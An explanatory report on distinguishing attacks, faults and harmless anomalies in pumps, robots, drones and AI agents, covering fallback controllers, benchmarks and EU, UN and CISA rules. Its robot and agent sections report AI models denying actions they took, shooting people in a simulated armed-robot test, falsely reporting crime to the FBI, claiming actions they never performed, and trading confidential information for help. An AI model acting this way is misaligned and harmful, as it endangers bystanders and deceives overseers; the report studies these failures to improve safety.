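The researchers generated the events themselves and chose each case to illustrate a point, so their result of four out of five isn't an accuracy rate. An analyst also has to select the relevant part of the program at the start and interpret the results at the end. The method needs complete logs and a history of normal values, which many plants lack. Hunter Watertech had to install logging at Maroochy after the trouble had begun.

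Both methods had difficulty when a fault and an attack happened at the same time. This matters for CyOTE's last step, in which a company chooses one response or the other. An attack is a poor reason to cancel the equipment inspection, and a broken part doesn't rule out interference. When the consequences are serious, the company should carry out both responses.

### When a better diagnosis is worth having

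All these methods take time or money, so it helps to know when their results would change what the plant does. Suppose a pump controller detects an anomaly it can't explain and has three possible responses. The costs below are invented and could be in thousands of dollars. Slowing down costs 10 in lost output, plus a further loss that is much smaller than the loss from carrying on at full speed.

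| Response | Attack | Fault | Harmless event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Slow down | 110 | 20 | 12 |

Start with only the first two responses. If the engineers put the chances at 2% for an attack, 38% for a fault and 60% for a harmless event, the average cost of carrying on is

$$0.02\times1000 + 0.38\times50 + 0.60\times5 = 42.$$

Stopping costs 40, so the pump should stop. If they lower the chance of an attack to 1% and raise that of a fault to 39%, carrying on costs

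$$0.01\times1000 + 0.39\times50 + 0.60\times5 = 32.5,$$

and the pump should carry on. The choice flips at about 1.8%. None of the methods above can reliably tell a 1% chance of attack from a 2% chance, and two careful engineers could easily differ by more than that.

Slowing down has the lowest average loss under both sets of probabilities, 17 with the first and about 16 with the second, so the system can choose it without settling which set is right. It remains the best response until the chance of an attack exceeds roughly a quarter.

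A new clue is therefore worth waiting for only if it could push the probability that far. If the chance of an attack starts at 2%, a weak sign like the one in Bowman and Maccarone's example raises it to just under 3%, and the pump should still slow down. A strong sign raises it from 2% to about 90%, and the pump should stop.

We can use the same figures to calculate the value of a perfect attack detector, one that always reveals at once whether an anomaly is an attack. If the pump can only stop or carry on, then with the detector it would stop for the 2% of anomalies that are attacks and carry on for the rest. The average cost per anomaly would fall from 40 to 22.8, a saving of 17.2. If the pump can also slow down, the detector reduces the average cost only from 17 to 15.6, a saving of 1.4, which is less than a tenth of the saving without that option.

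That comparison covers only the immediate response. The engineers still need the diagnosis to choose a repair and to decide whether to warn other plants, but they can make those decisions over days while the pump runs slowly.

### When there is no cheap middle course

Slowing down is the best choice in this example because it loses little output. If it lost 35 in output instead of 10, its average loss would be about 42 with the first set of probabilities and 41 with the second. Stopping would then be best with the first set and carrying on with the second, so the disputed percentage point would again change the decision.

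Some systems, such as an airliner in cruise or a refinery with a compromised safety controller, have no useful middle course. Designers can sometimes build one in advance, such as the float switch that might have kept Maroochy's pumps running, but an operator can't install one during an incident.

The probabilities are harder to estimate. If 38 of a hundred similar anomalies at a plant were sensor faults, it is reasonable to expect about as many in the next hundred, provided the equipment and the weather stay much the same. The chance of an attack can't be estimated this way, because it depends on what someone wants and is able to do, and it may jump overnight when a political crisis begins or an angry contractor loses a job.

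The chance that an anomaly is an attack can also depend on the plant's own rule for responding to anomalies. If an attacker learns that a plant keeps running through a certain kind of anomaly, its record of few attacks becomes a poor guide to the future. The Delft researchers partly addressed this by telling their experts to assume a "substantial" threat level. The resulting probabilities apply only to that level and to one type of floodgate, so operators would need new estimates whenever the threat changed.

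### Average cost or worst case?

One way to decide without estimating an attacker's intentions is to ignore the probabilities and choose the response whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 1,000 for carrying on, 110 for slowing down and 40 for stopping, so under this rule the pump should stop.

This rule is expensive if anomalies are common. Over 100 anomalies, always stopping costs 4,000, while slowing down costs about 1,700 with the first set of probabilities, even though two of the anomalies are attacks. The worst-case rule would also stop the pump even if the chance of an attack were one in a million. Operators would soon look for ways to switch the rule off.

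It also depends on which outcomes the designers included. Here the loss from stopping is always 40, which makes stopping look safer than it often is. If a hospital might run out of water and the loss from stopping could reach 200, the rule would choose slowing down instead. Stopping may have the worst outcome for an aircraft in flight or a sewage station that overflows when its pumps stop.

Choosing the action with the lowest average cost suits a company that handles hundreds of anomalies and can absorb an occasional loss. It is less suitable when an anomaly could kill people or destroy the company, because savings on other anomalies don't undo that. Assigning the disaster a much higher cost helps, but the choice then depends even more on a probability that nobody knows. If an attack costs 100,000 instead of 1,000, the choice between stopping and carrying on changes at an attack probability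 of about 0.02%.

Engineers can often avoid choosing between the two rules by using a range of probabilities. Suppose they agree only that the chance of an attack is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, with harmless events still at 60%. The original costs then give these averages:

| Response | Attack at 0.1% | Attack at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 24 | 118 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 |
| Slow down | 15 | 24 |

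Slowing down gives the smallest loss throughout the range, so the engineers don't need to agree on a figure. If the pump can't slow down, they can compare the two possible mistakes. Stopping when it should carry on adds at most 16 to the loss, while carrying on when it should stop adds up to 78. With that much uncertainty, the pump should stop. While it is stopped, the engineers can look for a clue strong enough to narrow the range.

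## Robots and AI agents tested on readings they cannot explain

Engineers can list a pump's likely problems and plan a response to each, but they can't do that for a delivery robot in a busy building or an AI agent running a shop. One approach, in use since the late 1990s, is to give the machine a second, simpler controller to fall back on. Researchers have also written software that replaces missing readings with estimates, and used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge whether an odd scene is dangerous.

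### A simple controller behind a capable one

The best controller for a robot may be one that nobody can prove safe. A neural network may steer better than a hand-written program, but engineers can't check its response to every possible input. The Simplex architecture lets a machine use such a controller anyway. It was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it, and it has three parts:

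- The capable controller normally runs the machine and needs no proof of safety.
- The simple controller may only be able to halt the machine, but engineers have verified that it works.
- The monitor, which engineers also verify beforehand, decides which controller is in charge.

Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to safely try out new controllers and update software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Later versions also protect against attacks.

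The monitor has to act before it is too late for the simple controller to help. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a "recovery region" containing only states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor switches to the simple controller at the edge of that region.

Suppose that a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and that the simple controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, so the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the brakes come on. The monitor must therefore take over at a distance of

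$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\Delta t = \frac{2^2}{2\times 1} + 2\times 0.1 = 2.2 \text{ metres}.$$

At 3 metres, the capable controller can still do what it likes. At 1 metre, braking can't prevent a collision.

When the robot is too close, braking is the right response whether the capable controller has a bug, an intruder is sending it commands, or the floor slopes, so the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) works the same way. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, its backup controller carries out a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, whether the pilot has fainted or misjudged the height.

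The drawback is that the capable controller has less freedom to act. If the floor might be wet and the brakes only half as strong, the robot in the example needs 4.2 metres to stop, and the monitor will often interrupt a controller that was doing nothing wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by giving the monitor several simple controllers to choose from and calculating a safe region for the current situation during the drive. The design stayed safe in tests with injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. But a monitor that uses the shorter stopping distance on dry floors depends on an additional reading to detect that the floor is dry.

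The monitor can also hand control back once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. A robot that has stopped in front of a wall is stable, but whatever caused it to drive towards the wall may still be present. A limit on the number of handovers would keep it from driving towards the same wall indefinitely.

### When the monitor's own readings are wrong

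If the robot's distance sensor reads one metre too high, the monitor takes over when the wall is really 1.2 metres away. The robot then hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, although the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes all worked as designed.

An extra metre of margin would have prevented this. Engineers can choose a margin that covers a sensor's normal error, but an attacker or a broken part can cause a larger error.

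False readings can also trigger an unnecessary fallback, as they did when two sensors froze on the A321 over Bilbao. A Simplex monitor with the same readings would not have prevented this.

It therefore helps if the monitor has its own sensor and the fallback needs as few readings as possible. A wheeled robot can brake without knowing where it is, but a drone needs its position to hover. The monitor also has to be out of an intruder's reach, unlike the Saudi refinery's safety controllers.

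### Drones and rovers that lose a sensor

If a vehicle can't safely stop and can't trust one of its sensors, it may be able to carry on with the others. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Iowa built a system for this called DeLorean, which they describe in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022). It works in four steps:

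1. During normal travel, the vehicle keeps a recent record of its position, speed and orientation.
2. A separate detector raises an alarm.
3. DeLorean compares the errors in the vehicle's estimates to work out which sensors are causing them.
4. It stops using those sensors and estimates the missing values from the record and a model of how the vehicle moves. The other sensors stay in use.

The researchers call the third step "attack diagnosis", but it identifies only which sensor is affected, not what caused the problem. DeLorean could presumably treat a broken sensor the same way, though its main results cover only attacks.

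An experiment with an earlier method showed why it is worth finding the bad sensors. Two of a drone's five sensors gave false readings, and the recovery software ignored all five, including the three good ones. During take-off, the drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres. Without any measurement of height, the software calculated that the drone was still too low, and the drone climbed to 18 metres. Its descent took about 20 seconds longer than planned, and it landed 15 metres from its target.

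Some of the same researchers then built *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024). They argue that a vehicle has not recovered if it avoids a crash but breaks the rules of its mission. In their test of an older method, a drone circling at 30 metres had orders to stay above 25. When its gyroscope gave false readings, the recovery software kept the drone in the air, but at 15 metres, where it might have hit something. When the drone received a false satellite position, it left its permitted area.

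SpecGuard learned to fly by trial and error in simulations, with a reward for following the rules. The reward was graded, so it fell as the drone came closer to an obstacle. Even when all its sensors worked, the drone broke rules more than 25% of the time with a pass-or-fail reward, but never with the graded one.

| | DeLorean | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Four real and two simulated | Real and simulated |
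| Sensors corrupted at once | One or several | One |
| Recovered | 93% when several sensors were corrupted | 92.1%, and over 90% on real vehicles |
| Finding the bad sensor | 96% of true cases found, 5% false positives | Left to separate software |
| What had to be trustworthy | The alarm detector, the readings at the start of the trip, and the onboard software | The alarm detector, the diagnosis, the other sensors, and the onboard software |

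SpecGuard followed the mission's rules in 87.5% of cases. If that figure and the 92.1% recovery rate cover the same cases, at least 4.6% of the vehicles recovered but broke a rule on the way. About one vehicle in 13 did not recover. This result is twice as good as that of earlier methods, but it is still poor for a drone flying above a crowd.

One version of SpecGuard takes over only after an alarm, and it brought vehicles back to safety three times as fast as a version that flew all the time. This reverses the Simplex design, because an ordinary controller flies the drone in good conditions and a learned one, which is much harder to verify, takes over when the sensors are at their worst. Dash and colleagues accept this because landing, the usual fallback, may put a drone down somewhere dangerous or into an attacker's hands. A simple monitor could still land the drone as a last resort if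 the learned controller flies it too low or too far.

DeLorean needs a record of good readings, so its results assume that the sensors are accurate at the start. An attacker could violate that assumption, and so could a sensor that was already broken at take-off. The researchers also left obstacles out of the vehicle's path. Both projects excluded attacks on the software and the radio link.

DeLorean filters out false alarms by requiring its own diagnosis to agree with the detector, and it cut unnecessary recoveries to about a quarter of what three other diagnosis methods produced. However, most recoveries could still be unnecessary when attacks are rare. If the detector raised 1,000 alarms and only 10 came from attacks (invented figures), DeLorean's published rates would mean responding to nearly all 10 attacks and to about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six recoveries would be unnecessary.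 This is tolerable if an unnecessary recovery delays the vehicle by only a few seconds, as may happen when it keeps using most of its sensors, but it would be much worse if each one ended with the vehicle landing in a field.

### Asking a language model about an odd scene

A drone's landing may be dangerous even when all its sensors are correct. If the landing pad is on fire, the drone's position and height readings will still look normal. Designers can train software to recognise a fire, but the next hazard may be one it wasn't trained to recognise, such as a dog asleep on the pad.

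In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA use language models for such cases, in a fast stage and a slow one. The fast stage only checks whether the scene is unusual. A small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that scenes with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software compares the new embedding $e_t$ with stored embeddings $e_i$ from earlier, uneventful trips. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

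$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and smaller when their directions differ. A familiar scene therefore scores close to −1, and a scene scores higher the less it resembles anything in the drone's experience.

This check ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a robot to carry, 357 times as fast as asking OpenAI's GPT-4 over the internet. That implies GPT-4 took about 18 seconds per answer. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel half a metre between fast checks, but 180 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The fast check also spotted anomalies better than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning.

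The alarm threshold still needs care. The researchers set it so that a chosen share of normal scenes falls below it. If that share is 95%, one normal check in 20 raises an alarm, which at 20 checks a second is an average of one false alarm per second. Even at 99.9% there would be more than one a minute. (In practice they would come in bunches, because successive images look alike.)

Most of these alarms should not end the flight, so the slow stage uses a larger language model to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous and choose a fallback, such as landing in a grassy field. Meanwhile the drone follows a path that lets it either continue its trip or reach any fallback. Sinha and colleagues tested this in simulations, on real drones, and in reconstructions of incidents with driverless cars.

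While waiting, the drone therefore follows by default a path that keeps its options open. It has to determine whether the scene is hazardous, not what caused the hazard, because a burning landing pad is unsafe whoever lit the fire. However, the method assumes that an answer arrives within a known time. The researchers suggest measuring typical network delays in the field, but those measurements may not hold during a power cut, as Waymo found in San Francisco. The drone needs one fallback that it takes automatically if the answer is late.

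The slow stage also reasons about a written description of the camera image, so a wrong or incomplete description can lead to a bad decision. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in December 2026 on six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well when the situations were described in words, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand what was around them. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

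The researchers designed these scenes to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often a household robot would do such things. But they are a reason to doubt any system for judging anomalies that has passed only written tests. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Investigators therefore can't treat a robot's own account of an incident as a substitute for a separate log.

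The actions available to a model also matter. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), the models controlled a simulated armed delivery robot that encountered events unrelated to its delivery. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, then continued the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Sinha's drone could only continue or choose a prepared fallback, so misjudging a scene would usually result in a failed delivery. Designers can exclude irreversible actions from a system's options even though they can't foresee every scene.

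### An ordinary delay taken for a crime

Language-model agents also get into trouble without any false readings. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the testing company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine, ordered goods by email and instructed a helper program to stock the shelves. The company tested each model five times.

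The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, against $844 for the one human who tried the task. But in its shortest run it never sold anything. When a supplier's expected delivery date came, the model told the helper to stock goods that had not arrived yet, and the helper reported errors.

The model treated the errors as a system failure and looked for a support team that did not exist, when it could have checked again later. It also thought that ten days without sales would end the business, when the rule was ten days of failing to pay the fee. It then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model took it for theft and wrote an email to the FBI's internet crime centre about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It counted $24 as stolen, which was 12 days of fees.

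The fee was an ordinary event that looked like an attack only because of the model's earlier mistake. If the business really had closed, an unexplained charge would have been worth querying. The error resembles the one in Illinois, where analysts connected a contractor's login to a broken pump, but here one model produced both the false premise and the accusation, with no colleague to question either.

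The model also had plenty of time before its situation became critical. Its remaining $476 would cover the fee for 238 days, so waiting until the afternoon would have made no real difference.

Other models also treated goods in transit as delivered, but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. It threatened legal action with 30 days' notice, then shortened the notice until it was demanding $30,926.50 within one second. OpenAI's o3-mini later spent about 1,300 messages describing actions without carrying them out. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up too, but eventually noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and sold some of the goods.

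Backlund and Petersson found almost no link between these breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full. A longer memory would probably not have helped much, but a simple rule might have. When a delivery is missing, the agent should check the stock again the next day, then ask the supplier, and accuse nobody until it has done both. The rule works whether the lorry is late, the order was mistyped or the supplier is dishonest. A Simplex monitor could enforce it by holding back any email to the police or a lawyer until a person has read it.

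### A robot that could not charge

Andon Labs saw a similar breakdown in a real robot, described in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). A language model chose the movements of the robot, a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner. During early development, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet again in control, the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock malfunctioned.

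The model first reported that docking had timed out with the battery at 19%, and suggested that the dock might be out of sight and that someone might need to move the robot. After a second failure, it recommended checking the dock's power supply. This was a sensible way to escalate, and it suited a hidden dock, a broken dock and a power cut equally well. But the only reply was the same instruction to dock. After more than 20 rounds, the model's output included pages of mock error messages, a claim that it had become conscious and a musical about docking.

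The strange text did no harm, and Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce it in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis as its attempts failed. The more serious fault was that the system around the model had no fallback for when a request went unanswered. After three failed attempts, a few lines of ordinary code could have stopped the motors, sent one last message and switched off everything except the radio. The robotaxis that waited in junctions for an assistant needed the same kind of fallback.

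The incident prompted the researchers to run a test in which they made it appear to a model that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information from an unattended desk. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without understanding that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but gave the laptop's location. An attacker can thus exploit a fault regardless of its cause. A robot with a flat battery is only a nuisance, so shutting down is a better fallback than accepting a stranger's terms.

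Several of the scored tasks also involved a mismatch between what the robot expected and what it found. In one, the robot had to bring butter to a person who was no longer at the place marked on the map, and it should have noticed this and asked where they were. All six models failed in all five attempts, while the human operators, who steered the same robot through a web page, always succeeded. In another, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models did so 10% of the time and the humans 67%. Over all the tasks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40% and the humans 95%.

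Gathering more evidence sometimes made things worse. One model drove its robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people, and the robot went over the edge. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly guessed which bag held the butter, but it turned the robot to get a better view, lost track of where it was and gave up. Both models had reason to look again, but doing so is safe only if the robot doesn't have to move into danger.

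### How newer models do

Models have improved quickly at operating robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog by itself. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task that people had completed in the earlier experiment. They add that this is "far from" having solved robotics. The experiment measured how fast a model could get a robot to do set tasks. It did not repeat Butter-Bench, and it provides little evidence about how a model would respond when a dock stops working.

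Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the vending test, with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a simulated year, and the best models on the leaderboard reach only a small fraction of that. In a variant with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rated Opus 4.8 much worse at the task than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

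The headline score in Vending-Bench 2 counts only the money a model has at the end of the year, so these balances do not show whether a model still mistakes a late delivery for fraud. A model could earn more by chasing every supplier aggressively, including honest ones whose lorries were late. The benchmark includes both bad faith and ordinary delay, so its records could show whether models confuse the two.

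### A fairer test

Each of these experiments covers part of the problem. SpecGuard and DeLorean were tested against attacks and Jäger's robots against injected faults, while the first vending agents' problems came mostly from their own misunderstandings. A better test would include an attack, a fault and an environmental event that produce identical readings at first, and would score what the machine does in each case.

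A simple test could use a charging dock that supplies no current when the robot arrives. The contacts may be dirty, the building may have lost power, or someone may have disabled the dock to keep the robot out of action, and the robot can't tell which at first. It should save its battery, report the problem once, and move out of the way if it is blocking a door. The test should score these actions and not the robot's guess about the cause, so a robot that names the cause correctly but then runs out of power in a fire exit should fail.

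Butter-Bench's scoring would need to change before it could test a robot's defaults. It gave zero both to a model that stopped because it was unsure and to one that confidently chose the wrong bag, although Sharrock and colleagues note that no answer is often better than an overconfident one. A test of defaults has to give credit for stopping, but not so much that a robot can pass by doing nothing.

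It would also need more runs. Vending-Bench and Butter-Bench ran each model five times per task. If a model gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a system has no failures in five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. For 30 runs, the number used for each shooting scene, the limit is about 10%, so "never" in one of those scenes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but not with one small physical robot.

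The score would also depend on the mix of causes. Suppose an agent handles 99% of faults well but only 50% of attacks. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores about 75%. At a site where one anomaly in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are faults, it would score 98.95%, because its weakness against attacks would barely lower the score. Testers should therefore include enough cases of each cause to measure the agent's performance on it, and publish the results separately so that a buyer can weight them by the risks at the site.

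## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Most official rules require a machine to stay safe when a reading is odd, whether or not it knows the cause, and leave investigators to find the cause later. But some of these rules treat attacks and accidents differently, for example in how much protection a manufacturer must provide or which events a company must report.

### Machines sold in the EU

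The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets safety requirements for machines such as factory robots and industrial pumps. Manufacturers must comply from 20 January 2027, according to *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, a guide from the automation supplier Phoenix Contact. Until then, a 2006 directive applies.

Control systems must withstand "intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The same clause therefore covers a forklift that knocks a robot's control cabinet and a stranger who changes the robot's speed limit, and neither may lead to a hazardous situation.

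However, the wording is slightly more lenient about attacks than about faults. Manufacturers must provide for outside influences only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and for attacks only if they are reasonably foreseeable. The next clause, on faults in the control system's hardware or logic, has neither limit. The difference is understandable because an engineer can list the ways a relay fails but not everything an attacker might try. But after an injury, someone may have to establish what caused it before deciding whether the manufacturer complied.

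Several other requirements apply regardless of the cause. A machine that loses its power or network connection must not become dangerous and must still be able to stop. After a stoppage, "whatever the cause", it may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, unless it is in automatic mode and restarting by itself creates no hazard. That exception suits a warehouse robot that paused because of a weak signal, but a robot that can't tell why it stopped may also be unable to tell whether restarting is safe.

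Nor does the regulation assume that stopping always helps. A manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

The machine must also collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, but it doesn't have to judge which kind it was. Such a record would have been useful at Maroochy, where repair staff and the attacker were both sending commands. The regulation also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions, available for five years after each upload. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, it requires records of safety decisions to be kept for one year. The log and the decision records are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so a company investigating a break-in may need other records.

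Most of the vehicles in the earlier incidents fall outside the regulation. It excludes cars and tractors that come under their own EU laws, as well as ships, trains and aircraft.

### Separate paragraphs for faults and attacks

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside it or in its surroundings. It suggests redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, but does not mention fail-safe plans.

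One fallback can serve both paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers faults, and paragraph 5, which covers attacks. If an AI system that sets pump speeds hands over to a simple controller whenever its readings are impossible, it doesn't need to know who or what produced them. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this, since it describes systems that "safely interrupt" their operation when certain anomalies appear. But if a company gives paragraph 4 to its safety engineers and paragraph 5 to its security staff, it could end up with two fallbacks and have to diagnose the cause before choosing between them.

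Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect anomalies, override its output, and stop it so that it halts "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). These requirements apply whatever the cause of the anomaly. A safe stop is possible only if the system can reach a safe state and someone has time to stop it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee, which was the difficulty for Waymo's remote assistants.

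The cause a monitoring tool looks for can determine whether the Act's high-risk rules cover it. In critical infrastructure, the rules apply to safety components, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes". For example, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns as high-risk, but not AI that watches the grid's communication network for intruders.

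Both tools might detect the same incident, one through voltage and the other through network traffic. A wrong result from the security tool could also lead an operator to shut down a healthy substation. A tool that tells faults from attacks, like the one Ahsan and colleagues built, would not be "solely" for cybersecurity, so it could count as high-risk if operators used it to make safety decisions.

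### Later dates for the AI rules

The dates changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 15 for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in water and electricity supply (originally 2 August 2026) |
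| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 15 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts, and equivalent requirements for AI in machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 14 and 15 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. So for up to 18 months, a new machine with AI in its safety system may have to meet only the general machinery rules.

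A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private water company could therefore buy a controller in 2029 that lacks the stop function Article 14 requires, because the manufacturer sold the first one in November 2027.

### A safe state for each danger

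Refineries and chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016), the international standard for safety instrumented systems. The standard divides such a system into safety functions, each protecting against one danger, such as too much pressure in a vessel. For each function, the designer must define the safe state, how quickly the system has to reach it and how operators reset the system afterwards.

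The function responds to the danger whatever its cause, so a feed valve closes at high pressure whether a pump has failed or an intruder has changed the pump's speed.

The designer must also look for safe states that become dangerous when they occur together. For example, a flare can burn off the gas released by one vessel, but six vessels releasing gas at once may overload it. Robotaxi companies could use the same check for cars that stop in their lanes.

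When the safety system detects a dangerous fault in its own parts, the standard also requires the plant to either go to its safe state or keep running with other protection in place while staff make repairs.

The 2016 edition added a security risk assessment. The company has to identify how someone could attack the safety system, or disable it by mistake, and what might happen as a result. It then has to design the system to be resistant enough to those threats. This affects the locks, the network connections and who may change the program, but usually not what the valve does when the pressure rises.

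The two requirements depend on each other, because a safe state is little use if an intruder can stop the controller from reaching it. In 2017, the Saudi refinery's controllers reached their safe state even though intruders had altered them. A spring-loaded relief valve gives better protection against tampering of this kind, since nobody can reprogram it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification, covers the same overlap between security and safety controls for machines rather than process plants.

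### Cars that can't continue

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a person stays in the driver's seat. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request. It slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops.

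After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately, so the timing depends on how serious the problem is, not on what caused it. The car must also stop after any collision it can detect. A similar rule would have helped Cruise's car in San Francisco.

Ten seconds is a long way at motorway speed. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, and permits lane changes. If the car waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, it travels

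$$36.1\times10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2\times4} \approx 524 \text{ metres}$$

before it stops. That works only if its sensors remain good enough to steer for half a kilometre. A car with unreliable cameras needs the immediate stop.

A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. A car approved under Regulation No. 157 must also comply with it. As with IEC 61511, the security rule concerns prevention, and the safety rule determines what the car does if prevention fails.

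Neither the United States nor China, which suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, applies these two regulations. Regulation No. 157 relies on a driver, so it would not fit a robotaxi anyway. UN negotiators have drafted a wider regulation on automated driving that also covers driverless vehicles.

### AI in industrial control systems

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in total, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. This joint advice for operators of power plants, waterworks and similar sites is voluntary.

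The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also warn that when AI controls a process directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. The plant therefore needs automatic limits as well as human approval.

CISA and its partners recommend setting such limits in advance. If the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold, the plant should go back to "traditional automation or manual" control. This fallback works whether the model has become outdated, a sensor has failed or someone has tampered with the data.

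The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode the skills staff need for manual control, making it a less reliable fallback. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because AI may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. Models have become much more capable since, but the advice still seems right for now, given how often models misunderstood their surroundings in the robot tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues. A language model can reasonably help an operator read a long alarm log, while simpler and better-tested equipment decides whether to close a valve.

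The advice also recommends recording the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of users and machines, so that an investigator can later see whether a strange command came from the AI or from somebody's login. CISA and its partners want response plans to include steps for both an attack on an AI system and an ordinary AI failure.

### From sabotage to a list of events

North American electricity companies once had to report sabotage under a dedicated rule. In 2007 the US energy regulator, FERC, told NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, to define "sabotage" more precisely. NERC eventually dropped the term instead. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2013) accepted the change on 20 June, and the new rule took effect at the start of 2014.

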